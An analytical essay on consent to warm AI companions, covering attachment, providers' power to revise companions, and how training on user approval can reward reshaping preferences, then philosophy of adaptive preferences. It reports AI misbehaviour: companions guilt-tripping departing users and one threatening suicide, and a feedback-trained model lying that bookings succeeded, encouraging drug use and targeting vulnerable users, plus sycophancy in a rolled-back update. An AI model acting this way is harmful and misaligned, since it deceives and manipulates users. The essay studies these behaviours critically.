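Besides measuring usage, a provider could ask people whether they still enjoy the style. This would identify someone who keeps using it without pleasure. But someone else might still enjoy the conversations and regret how much of her week they take up, so the provider would have to ask about that too.

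### What leaving costs

A person who consents to something ongoing can normally withdraw that consent later. This right is an important safeguard for Ana, because she couldn't know on day 1 how the friendly style would affect her. It protects her less if the style itself has made leaving painful.

Switching to the plain style takes one tap on day 30, as it did on day 1, but by then the user may miss the friendly style. Most people would probably miss it only a little. In the four-week trial, the average rating for sadness that conversations were over stayed below the midpoint of the scale. Some users become much more attached. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes a mother who considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion and is working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

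People may hesitate to leave an AI companion not only because they are attached to it but also for its sake, if they half believe that it has feelings. After four weeks with relationship-seeking AI, people were slightly more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious (by 4.9 points out of 100).

Companions can make this hesitation worse. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had decided to delete her companion after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". Another person wanted to give up the Kindroid app but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. In the most extreme case, a user who wanted to end the relationship received the reply "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself". Such pressure doesn't always work, since six of the 16 people in the study had ended their relationships.

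Emotional manipulation may be common in companion apps. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major apps, five of which used it when users said goodbye. The tactics included guilt and the fear of missing out, and they increased engagement. When a user stays on after such a farewell, the provider can't fairly count the extra time as a sign that she approves of the app's relational style.

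### The comparison with friendship

Human friendships are also painful to leave. A woman who fell out with her closest friend would probably grieve for months, but nobody would conclude that she never freely chose the friendship. Excitement fades in good marriages too, while attachment deepens. If the pain of leaving invalidated consent, consent would be weakest in the relationships that matter most to people. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who studies AI companions, says that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security.

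This is a good reply to the view that attachment by itself invalidates Ana's choice. Kirk's team answer that human relationships usually give people more as they deepen, whereas their participants felt less understood over time and ended up no healthier. But a month of ten minutes a day with an assigned stranger might not improve anyone's health either. The trial doesn't show that an AI relationship of several years, which someone chose for herself, has no benefits.

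Whether the difficulty of leaving is objectionable depends on where it comes from. Grief at losing a friend comes from having valued her. If the friend threatens suicide to keep you from going, she makes leaving harder and wrongs you by doing so, even though you chose the friendship freely. A provider decides how its AI responds to goodbyes, and it can earn more when people stay. If it trains or instructs the AI to plead with them, it makes leaving harder in the same way.

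The comparison with friendship also doesn't help a provider that treats users' silence as consent. People stay in friendships they have outgrown, often for years, because ending them would be unpleasant.

### When the provider changes the style

Sometimes the provider ends the arrangement. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two chatbot updates. In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic.

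In the 30 days after each update, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in words like "depressed" or "can't cope".

The researchers classified what people wrote and didn't assess anyone's health. People who post on these forums are also more likely to be heavy users. OpenAI had announced its update in advance and Replika had not, which could explain why OpenAI's users seemed less upset. The difference could equally be due to Replika being built for intimate relationships.

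A style setting may not restore what attached users lose when a model changes. Semafor reports that OpenAI built the "warmth" people liked in GPT-4o into its newer models, but that the new models communicated differently and some users kept mourning the old one. Lee and colleagues studied people with companions on general-purpose chatbots and found that changes such as new models and safety restrictions disrupted these relationships more than the opinions of friends or the public did. Some users tried to recover their companions by rewriting their instructions or moving them to another platform. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found no platform that had deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end.

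Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that providers wrong their users in a way that goes beyond the loss of a product feature, and that the wrong begins before any update. A provider can decide how an AI companion treats its user, or replace the companion while the relationship carries on. No outsider has this power over an ordinary friendship, where both people's conduct comes from themselves. The user also can't hold the provider to account within the relationship, because the companion she would complain to didn't make the change.

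Lange compares this to the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano secretly supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she would still be speaking to Christian, who isn't responsible for the words. The provider, from outside the relationship, can rewrite how the AI treats the user, which Lange calls "unilateral relationship revision power".

This power isn't wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. Lange objects to combining it with a design that leads people to expect commitment. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust can't then excuse himself by saying he never formally promised her anything. Lange thinks terms of service don't solve the problem either, because a disclaimer doesn't cancel the expectations that a companion's daily behaviour creates. He regards the wrong as "pro tanto", meaning that it is a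 weighty reason against such a design but other reasons could outweigh it.

The argument captures a real difference from friendship. A friend may also turn cold, but she has her own stake in the friendship, and you can ask her what happened. The provider can change millions of relationships with a single decision, and it doesn't lose them in the way its users do. The argument is also more plausible because its scope is limited. It doesn't apply to a companion that a user runs and controls on her own computer. Lange thinks it applies more weakly to a general-purpose chatbot like Ana's, because the provider may have foreseen and permitted the attachment without designing for it.

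Users have a little more power than this suggests. According to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again after thousands of people protested. Lange would say that they won as customers and that nobody within the relationship had answered for the change. That is true, though someone who only wanted her companion back might not mind. But the protest worked because thousands of users objected at once. One user whose companion changed in a way nobody else noticed would have much less chance of getting the change reversed.

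Lange may also dismiss disclosure too quickly. His argument works well against a clause in terms of service that nobody reads, but it is less clear that it works against a companion that regularly reminds the user, in plain words, that its maker may change it. Lange answers that people form the expectations anyway, because the design affects them despite what they know. A provider could test this psychological claim by giving some users the reminders and seeing whether they take a later change better than users who did not get them.

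If Ana agreed on day 30 to keep the friendly style, she agreed to the style she had been using, not to a different one that the provider later gives the same name. Lange proposes that providers notify users of changes to an AI's personality and give them a period in which to opt out. He also thinks a provider shouldn't let its AI promise "I'll always be here for you" unless the provider is prepared to keep that promise.

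But some changes protect users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too sycophantic, and few people would have wanted it to wait for every user's permission. The decision is harder if Ana's provider discovers, after a year, that the friendly style makes some people lonelier. Keeping the style continues the harm, but making the AI more distant hurts people whose attachment the provider helped to create. Asking users won't settle the matter, because those who most want to keep the style may include those it has affected most. The provider could make the change gradually and help people through it, and it should pay for this, since it built the style and earned money from it.

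## How training on users' approval can reward changing their preferences

In the trials described so far, researchers kept an AI's style fixed and studied its effects on users. Providers, however, keep changing the style by training their models on users' reactions. If a month with the friendly style changes what Ana approves of, it also changes what the next model learns from. A model trained this way can score higher by changing Ana's preferences than by serving the ones she started with, even if nobody at the company wants that.

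### The feedback loop in recommender systems

Researchers first studied this problem in recommender systems, the software that picks the videos, posts or products a person sees. A recommender uses a user's clicks to estimate what she likes and choose what to show her next. If the items it shows also change what she likes, the system is learning from behaviour it helped to cause. Someone who clicks on a cooking video out of mild curiosity gets more cooking videos, comes to care about cooking, and clicks on more of them.

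Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. A recommender trained to maximise engagement over a long period therefore scores higher if it moves people towards tastes that produce more engagement. Engagement figures won't show that this has happened, because a system could completely overwrite what someone likes and still look successful as long as she kept clicking.

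Carroll and colleagues propose that companies predict such shifts before they release a new recommender. A company can't observe preferences directly, but it has records of what it showed people and what they chose. If it assumes some rule for how preferences lead to choices, it can train a neural network on those records to estimate a user's preferences and how they will change. To test an unreleased recommender, the company has the recommender pick some items, uses the network to predict the user's choice, adds that choice to the user's history, and repeats.

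The company must then decide which shifts are bad. The paper names two "safe shifts", assumed not to be especially harmful, rather than defining bad ones, and flags recommenders that cause shifts far from these. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other is the "natural" shift, meaning how her preferences would have changed if the recommender had shown her random items, which roughly approximates having no recommender.

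This gives three ways to score a user's choices: by the preferences she has when she makes them, by those she started with, and by those she would have developed naturally. A penalised recommender maximises the sum of the three scores. The table shows the average scores over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
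| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its choices scored slightly below zero when judged by its users' original preferences. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30% and kept users much closer to both sets of safe preferences. These scores use the true rules for how the simulated preferences changed, which no company would know. When the researchers used their trained network instead, it ranked the two long-term recommenders in the same order but overestimated the unpenalised one's sum, at 8.91 instead of 6.33.

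Carroll and colleagues simulated all of the users and made those with certain tastes choose more predictably, so that a recommender would gain by shifting preferences. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a recommender that shifts preferences, but not how often real recommenders do so.

### Experiments with real feeds

The evidence on real users is mixed, and most of it concerns political opinions, which may behave differently from tastes. The clearest positive result comes from a 2023 experiment on the social network X, in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one engaged more and became more conservative on current issues. They were 4.7 percentage points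 more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, and 5.5 points more likely to think the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable.

Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effect. According to the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, this was because people kept following the accounts they had started following while the algorithm was on. The experiment found no effect on which party people identified with, so the algorithm may have changed fairly shallow opinions.

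This asymmetry could explain why some earlier experiments found little effect. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes that large studies, including a collaboration with Meta, found hardly any change in attitudes when researchers switched the algorithm off, but couldn't show whether it had already shaped people's views. A provider that tested its friendly style only by removing it for existing users could miss the style's effect for the same reason.

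In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. They slanted the recommendations to create filter bubbles and rabbit holes, and found limited effects on people's opinions. But participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments provide little evidence about effects that take weeks to build up.

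Recommendations can also change what people choose without changing their tastes. In a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) found that recommending a film made people more likely to watch it, changed their beliefs about how good it was, and led them to look for more information. In the terms used for Ana's choice, this is learning, because it changes what people expect rather than what they value.

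None of these experiments shows that a recommender changed people's opinions because doing so increased its reward. X's algorithm might promote posts that hold attention, and people's opinions might change as a side effect of reading them. To work out when changing users would increase a system's reward, researchers need a model in which users' preferences can change.

### A model in which the judge can change

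Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for some outcomes and not others. The standard mathematical model of this, a Markov decision process, has one reward function that never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI can alter. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, and write it as

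M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible situations, such as how many warm sessions Ana has had.
- Θ is the set of states of mind she could be in. Each one, θ, includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI, such as running a warm or a plain session.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that an action leads to a given next situation and a given next state of mind.
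- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is how good a step is, as judged by someone in state of mind θ.

The AI's influence enters through T, since its action can affect Ana's next state of mind as well as her situation. That matters because of R_θ, which lets two states of mind give the same session different scores. Somebody then has to decide which state of mind does the scoring. One natural answer is the real-time objective, which judges each moment by the preferences the person holds at that moment:

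U_RT = Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to H − 1

Here H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system adds up its rewards. The objective sounds fair because the person having a conversation seems to be the right one to judge it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained for long-term engagement already optimise a very similar objective, since each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks.

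In their example, an invented user, Bob, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one, because Bob still judges it by his original preferences. It gains 100 points for each later exposure, because he is now a believer. If the system plans over three or more steps, it scores higher on the real-time objective by converting him.

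Their theorem generalises this to cases with two possible states of mind, where a certain action moves the person from the first to the second and nothing moves her back. It compares two long-run averages of reward per step. The first is what the system can earn after the change, as scored by the new preferences. The second is the best it can earn if it never causes the change, as scored by the old preferences. If the first average is higher by any fixed amount, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the change. This is because any loss of reward from changing her happens once, while the gain recurs at every later step and eventually exceeds the loss.

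The condition compares scores from two different judges, so it can hold when the person is no better off, or when her old self would have been horrified. Philosophically, there may be no common scale on which the new Ana's enjoyment is greater than the old Ana's. But a provider still scores both with the same metrics, and the new Ana counts for more if she talks for longer or gives more thumbs-ups.

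### Ana's sessions in numbers

Suppose the provider's system chooses the style of every session. At first, Ana values a plain session at 1 and a warm one at 0. After five warm sessions, she permanently values a plain session at 0 and a warm one at 3. Over H sessions, using only the plain style earns H points. Using only the warm style earns nothing from the first five sessions and 3 points from each later one, for a total of 3(H − 5) when H is at least 5.

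| Sessions planned for | Plain total | Warm total | Style with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Plain |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | Plain |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | Warm |
| 30 | 30 | 75 | Warm |

The warm total is higher when 3(H − 5) > H, or H > 7.5. A system that plans for at least eight sessions will therefore be warm from the first, even though Ana won't value the first five warm sessions.

The new preference needs to be only slightly stronger than the old one. If five warm sessions left Ana valuing warmth at 1.1, the warm style would earn more total approval after 55 sessions, or about eight weeks of daily use. If they left her valuing it at 1 or less, it would never earn more, and training would not reward changing her preference.

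The winning total over eight sessions is 9, a score Ana would never give. Eight warm sessions are worth 0 by her original values and 24 by her new ones. The real-time objective reaches 9 because it scores the first five sessions by her original values and the last three by her new ones.

This can happen without anyone intending to change Ana's preferences or any engineer writing anything about them. Reinforcement learning tries out different behaviour and makes whatever was followed by higher rewards more likely. Runs that begin with five warm sessions end with higher total rewards, so training makes such runs more likely.

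A product team could get the same result without reinforcement learning. Suppose it gives the plain style to half of its new users and the warm style to the other half, and everyone has one session a day. If all of them are like Ana, plain would lead by 7 to 6 in a one-week test, and warm would lead by 15 to 10 in a ten-day test. After ten days, the team would probably report that users like the warm style better, which would be true by then.

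The penalty from the 2022 recommender paper would help here. Assume Ana's values would have stayed the same without the warm sessions, so her initial and natural preferences are identical. A plain session then scores 1 on each of the three measures, or 3 in total. A warm session after the change scores 3 by her current preferences and 0 by the other two, so the warm style never makes up for the five sessions it lost. But if the five sessions left her valuing warmth at 4, the warm style would overtake the plain one after 20 sessions. The penalty reduces the reward for changing her but doesn't rule it out. It would also count against a change she would have been glad of, such as learning to talk about her feelings. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare seven other objectives for people whose preferences change, and find fault with all of them.

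### Why a short horizon is not enough

If long horizons create the incentive, a provider could train its system to look only one session ahead. This works in Ana's case because a plain session is worth 1 on day 1 and a warm one 0. Carroll and colleagues explain why it doesn't work in general.

Some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes people trust the recommendations less later, so a system with a horizon of one step will keep serving it, whereas one with a longer horizon might account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. If Ana had valued each of her first five warm sessions at 2 instead of 0, a system with a horizon of one would have chosen warm every time for that immediate value alone, and changed her values as a side effect. In the 2022 simulation, even the short-horizon recommender pushed users towards the same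 tastes as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

Another difficulty is that people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual training of language models on human ratings to an objective under which the person judges everything that came before from their final state of mind. Under this objective, converting Bob is rewarded even with a horizon of one, because Bob does the scoring after he has been converted. A flattering reply can likewise influence its own rating within a minute.

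A short horizon also doesn't help someone whose preferences have already changed. A system that serves only current wants will keep giving the new Ana warm sessions forever, because in this example she never stops wanting them. Repeatedly asking people what they want and retraining on the answers may not help either. As the 2024 paper notes, a person whose preferences have changed may just ask for things to stay as they are. Ana's second yes could be such a request.

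### How chatbots learn from approval

Most chatbot companies use some form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two replies to the same message, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Each comparison concerns a single reply, so the procedure doesn't account for the reply's effects a month later. A longer feedback loop forms when the company repeats the procedure.

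*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a loop at Meta, where a team developed 15 generations of a model to make AI characters more engaging. People create these characters and talk to them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing each version, the team collected conversations, paid annotators to rank replies by how engaging they were, and trained the next version mainly on those rankings. The team also built models to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up, but ended up using these predictive models only to select training examples, because signals from users were noisy.

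Each round of reinforcement learning improved only the last reply in a fixed conversation, a horizon of one. But the conversations came from people who had been talking to earlier versions. Using conversations with the latest version instead of older ones increased how much active users engaged by 10.6%. Seven of the eight models that Meta tested after the public launch increased engagement over a week, and the best increased how much active users engaged by 19.4%. Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%.

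These gains would look the same whether the new models satisfied people's existing tastes or strengthened them. A seven-day comparison of two models would also miss most slow changes. If months of use had made people want more warmth, both groups would have wanted it from the start of the test.

### Training against simulated users

Testing whether training on approval leads a model to manipulate people would be unethical with real users, so researchers have simulated them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used other language models to simulate users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on these ratings over several rounds.

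Within a few rounds, the model began doing harmful things that earned good ratings. It encouraged people who wanted to use drugs or steal, and told users that a failed booking had gone through. In one version, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions, for instance as people who depended too much on the chatbot, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

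In one scenario, users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation was set up so that those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. This is close to Ana's case, in which the warm style also changes her first and gets her approval afterwards. Williams and colleagues admit that the simulation's setup is unrealistic.

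The remedies were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples made little difference, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another AI filtered out the harmful conversations, the model stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"). Standard tests for sycophancy often failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

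Conversations in this study lasted one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried up to ten exchanges, but training was too unstable to show more harm. Their results are strong evidence that a model can learn to game ratings, but much weaker evidence that it can learn to change someone's tastes over a month.

### The April 2025 rollback

A milder failure occurred in a real product about half a year later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and soon had to withdraw it for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Together with other changes, this "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger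 and urged them to act on impulse.

In a small trial before the launch, people who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version.

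The update was fully released for only a few days, and OpenAI did not report that the update had changed what anyone wanted. The episode shows that training on users' approval can reward agreeableness in a real product, and that the company can miss this when ratings are good.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement about the rollback, said that the company had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that, like clickbait, people enjoy at first and later resent. But it also lengthens the horizon, and Ana's example shows that a longer horizon can reward changing a person. If OpenAI asked users after a month how satisfied they were, Ana would say she was very satisfied, so the remedy works only for influence that people come to regret.

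### How much of the agreeableness comes from approval

Studies from late 2026 complicate the picture of how models become agreeable. In the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, the model had information about which users would reward bad behaviour, which models usually lack. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated users, varying from 0% to 50% the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

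The original model told 34% of the people at fault that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure about the same, but it rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the training users. The model still distinguished who was at fault as well as before, but it had become more likely to side with anyone. The figure rose by 11 points for people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, almost as much as the 13-point rise for those who made no request. When the model had access during training to what each user wanted, it mostly learned to side with the validation-seekers rather than with everyone.

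How Ana's AI responds to her may therefore depend on what other users want, even if she asks it to be frank. This suggests a loop in which warm AIs lead more users to seek validation, and training on those users' reactions makes the next model more validating. If warm AIs led another 10% of users to seek validation, the next model trained on those users' reactions would side with people at fault 3 or 4 percentage points more often, and it would do so with everyone. Zhang and colleagues tested only how users' preferences affect the trained model, using simulated users and mainly one small model. Nobody has shown that warm AIs make more users seek validation.

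Approval may also matter less than these studies suggest. Researchers have found that some kinds of sycophancy increase after training on human feedback, but *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or both are responsible. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example conversations, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy measured after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

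This is good evidence against blaming all sycophancy on users' approval. It applies less well to the April 2025 update, where the new signal came from a product's own users, and to the repeated loop that Meta describes, because Yang and colleagues studied published sets of preferences, each of which the developers had used once.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), another group at Meta, found in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that people's preference for agreement is weaker than many researchers assumed. They graded replies in three large sets of human ratings. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, voters on a public site that compares chatbots still favoured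 the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of training on approval therefore depends a good deal on whom the company asks and how.

The largest effect that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in deployment came from putting a profile of the user just before her question. Across 14 models, this made inappropriate agreement 7 points more common without any training. An AI that stores more about Ana each week could grow more agreeable over the month even if the provider never updated the model. Her wants might then change even though no training had rewarded changing them.

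### From an incentive to evidence

Mathematical analysis shows that some kinds of training reward a system for changing its users. In simulations, training can find strategies that raise approval at the user's expense. Trials with people, such as the four-week one with the steered AI, show that an AI's style can change what they want. But no published study seems to have traced this whole process in one deployed product, from a reward for changing people, to a model that learned to do it, to users who changed as a result.

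A change in users' preferences can look the same to them whether training rewarded it or it was a by-product. A friendly style could change what people want without giving the provider any incentive to cause the change, perhaps because they talk just as much as before. Where an incentive does exist, the training may be too weak for it to have an effect, as in the ten-step experiments by Williams and colleagues. An incentive also shows only that the best-scoring system would change its users' preferences, and real training rarely finds that system.

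The distinction affects how much weight Ana's answer on day 30 deserves. If her wants changed as a by-product, her yes is at least independent of the training's goal. But if the provider chose its models by how much users approved after a month, it was selecting for her yes, and a high approval rate mainly shows that the selection worked.

To find out which is happening, a provider could randomly assign new users to successive versions of its model and ask them on day 1 and day 30 how much they value different kinds of conversation. It would then score each version by the preferences users had at the time and again by their day-1 preferences. If newer versions do better on both scores, they are probably serving people better. If they do better only on the first, and users' preferences shift more with each version, the higher approval probably comes from changing what users want. With Ana's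 figures for eight sessions, the warm style beats the plain one 9 to 8 by her preferences at the time, but loses 8 to 0 by her day-1 preferences.

That test would still need a control group, since people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the AI, and it relies on people reporting them accurately. Outsiders can't easily run it because they don't have the older versions of the model or know what the provider rewarded in training.

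## When the origin of a preference weakens consent

Suppose Ana's provider runs that test and finds that her month with the friendly style made her want someone to tell about her day. Her yes on day 30 is still sincere, and other people have shaped many of her wishes without spoiling her consent. So the origin of this wish weakens her consent only if something about how the AI changed her sets it apart from the others. Philosophers have argued about such cases for more than forty years, mostly using examples of poverty and the oppression of women.

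### The fox and the grapes

In a fable, a fox can't reach some grapes he wants, so he decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* to illustrate adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to a restricted set of options. The fox has learned nothing about how the grapes taste. He has changed what he wants to match what he can get, without noticing.

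People can also deliberately change their wants to fit their options. Someone who knows she will never be able to afford to travel might try to take more interest in the birds near her home. Elster calls this character planning, and he doesn't think it has the same fault. But *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) argues that Elster never properly explains why only the fox's change is bad. It can't be because the change was unconscious, since people don't consciously decide to want food or sleep either.

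Another possible explanation is that the birdwatcher's meta-preferences, her preferences about what to want, guided the change. Colburn answers this with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A wife doesn't want to wash the dishes, but her upbringing has made her want to have only obedient desires. If she suppresses her reluctance for that reason, a meta-preference has guided the change, yet she doesn't seem any freer.

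Colburn's own explanation is that the fox is under covert influence. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it could no longer explain the preference once she knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People come out wanting ice cream and think they want it because it tastes good. Someone who then learns about the frames may still want one, but she will need another reason, such as a fondness for raspberry ripple. The fox couldn't keep believing that the grapes are sour if he knew he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. The birdwatcher isn't under covert influence, because she knows why she took up birds and still likes them. An influence that happens to be hidden but would work as well in the open isn't covert either.

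Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn has not shown anything wrong with preferences formed this way. Bruckner's earlier paper, *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), defends many adaptive preferences as fully rational and uses the person's own appraisal to tell the good ones from the bad. This seems right about someone who learns about the frames, doesn't mind, and enjoys her ice cream. But she can't properly appraise the preference until somebody tells her about the frames, and the cinema has a reason not to tell her. Colburn's test is useful for consent even if Bruckner is right, because it identifies what a person would have to know before her appraisal counted for much.

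### Lonely users and cultivated users

Marek, another invented user, works nights in a town where he knows nobody. He turned to a warm AI because he had no one else to talk to. Ana has friends, and her taste for more warmth came from the AI. Her preference is endogenous, but she wasn't adjusting to the lack of anything. Only Marek could have an adaptive preference in Elster's sense, because human company was unavailable to him.

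Even Marek may not have adapted. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes a teenager whose first choice of career is composing, followed by philosophy and then law. She discovers that she lacks the talent to compose and takes up philosophy. She hasn't adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. She would have adapted only if she came to prefer philosophy to composing, so that she would choose it even if she could be a composer. By this standard, Marek has adapted if he would now choose the AI over a good friend who lived next door and kept the same hours. If he would rather have the friend, he hasn't adapted and is making the best of his situation.

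That difference affects what Marek's consent covers. According to Enoch, people often consent to one thing rather than another without consenting to having only those options. His example, taken from John Stuart Mill, is a woman in a nineteenth-century Mormon community who becomes a man's third wife. If her only alternative was the stigma of staying single, she may have agreed to the marriage without agreeing to have only those two options. Marek has similarly agreed to talk to an AI rather than to nobody. The provider can rely on that consent when its AI talks to him, but it can't cite his choice as evidence that people prefer AI to human company. Taking the AI away would not help him if it left him as isolated as before.

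A user can start out like Ana and end up like Marek. If Ana lets her friendships lapse during a year of easy conversations with the AI, she may find human company hard to get and tell herself that she never much liked it. Her dislike would then be a response to a lack of company that the AI helped cause.

Colburn doesn't discuss AI, but his test distinguishes between two things that might have changed Ana, the AI's warmth and its flattery. She knows that the AI is warm, and she would probably still like warmth after learning that a month of warm replies had made her fond of it. But suppose she wants these conversations partly because the AI keeps telling her how perceptive she is, and she then learns that it tells nearly everyone this. The praise would lose most of its effect, so it was a covert influence. The training described earlier is also hidden from her, but she could learn that the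 provider selects its models by users' approval and still like this one for the same reasons as before.

Colburn allows one exception. A person who has tried and failed to change her own character might deliberately ask an expert in hidden persuasion to change it, knowingly choosing to be influenced by covert techniques. Ana could similarly ask an AI to make her more sociable by whatever subtle means work best, but she never asked for the friendly style to change her in this way.

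### Judging a preference by how well the person lives

Someone raised to expect very little may never have wanted more, unlike Elster's fox, who wanted the grapes before he gave them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* recounts Martha Nussbaum's example of Vasanti, an Indian woman whose husband abused her. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also "a part of women's lot in life". Nussbaum attributes such attitudes to lifelong habituation. She judges them by what people need to live well, including safety from violence, so she can criticise Vasanti's situation even if Vasanti would not.

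Serene Khader also starts from flourishing. She is most concerned about preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that the person formed in bad conditions and would probably give up in better ones. On her view, which she calls weakly perfectionist, someone can have such a preference and still be autonomous. An aid worker who meets Vasanti should therefore help her get better options and talk with her about what she wants, instead of treating her as incapable of deciding.

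Applied to AI, these accounts give more reason to worry about Marek than about Ana. If he now avoids people who would be glad to know him, he may be missing something nearly everyone needs, and he might well change his mind if he had company. Ana still sees her friends. Warmth made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health in the four-week trial, so a preference for it doesn't clearly conflict with flourishing.

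But whether a preference is good for someone doesn't determine whether her consent is valid. People validly agree to things that are bad for them, such as smoking. And if the AI secretly manipulated Ana into going to bed earlier, she would have a legitimate complaint even if she felt better in the mornings.

Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that if the standard examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He takes no position on whether the examples are troubling. The birdwatcher's case supports his argument, since she adapted and nothing is wrong. Vasanti's case does too, because the violence would be just as bad if she had accepted it for some other reason.

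Enoch agrees that adapting is often wise but thinks it usually involves a kind of irrationality. The teenager decides that philosophy is better than music because it hurts to want what she can't have, not because she has learned anything about either. Enoch compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone will pay you to. The money makes the belief worth having but is no evidence that it is true. Still, a preference can be irrational in this way and entirely the person's own. You aren't stealing the teenager's instruments if she lets you take them because she now prefers philosophy.

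### Enoch's argument from injustice

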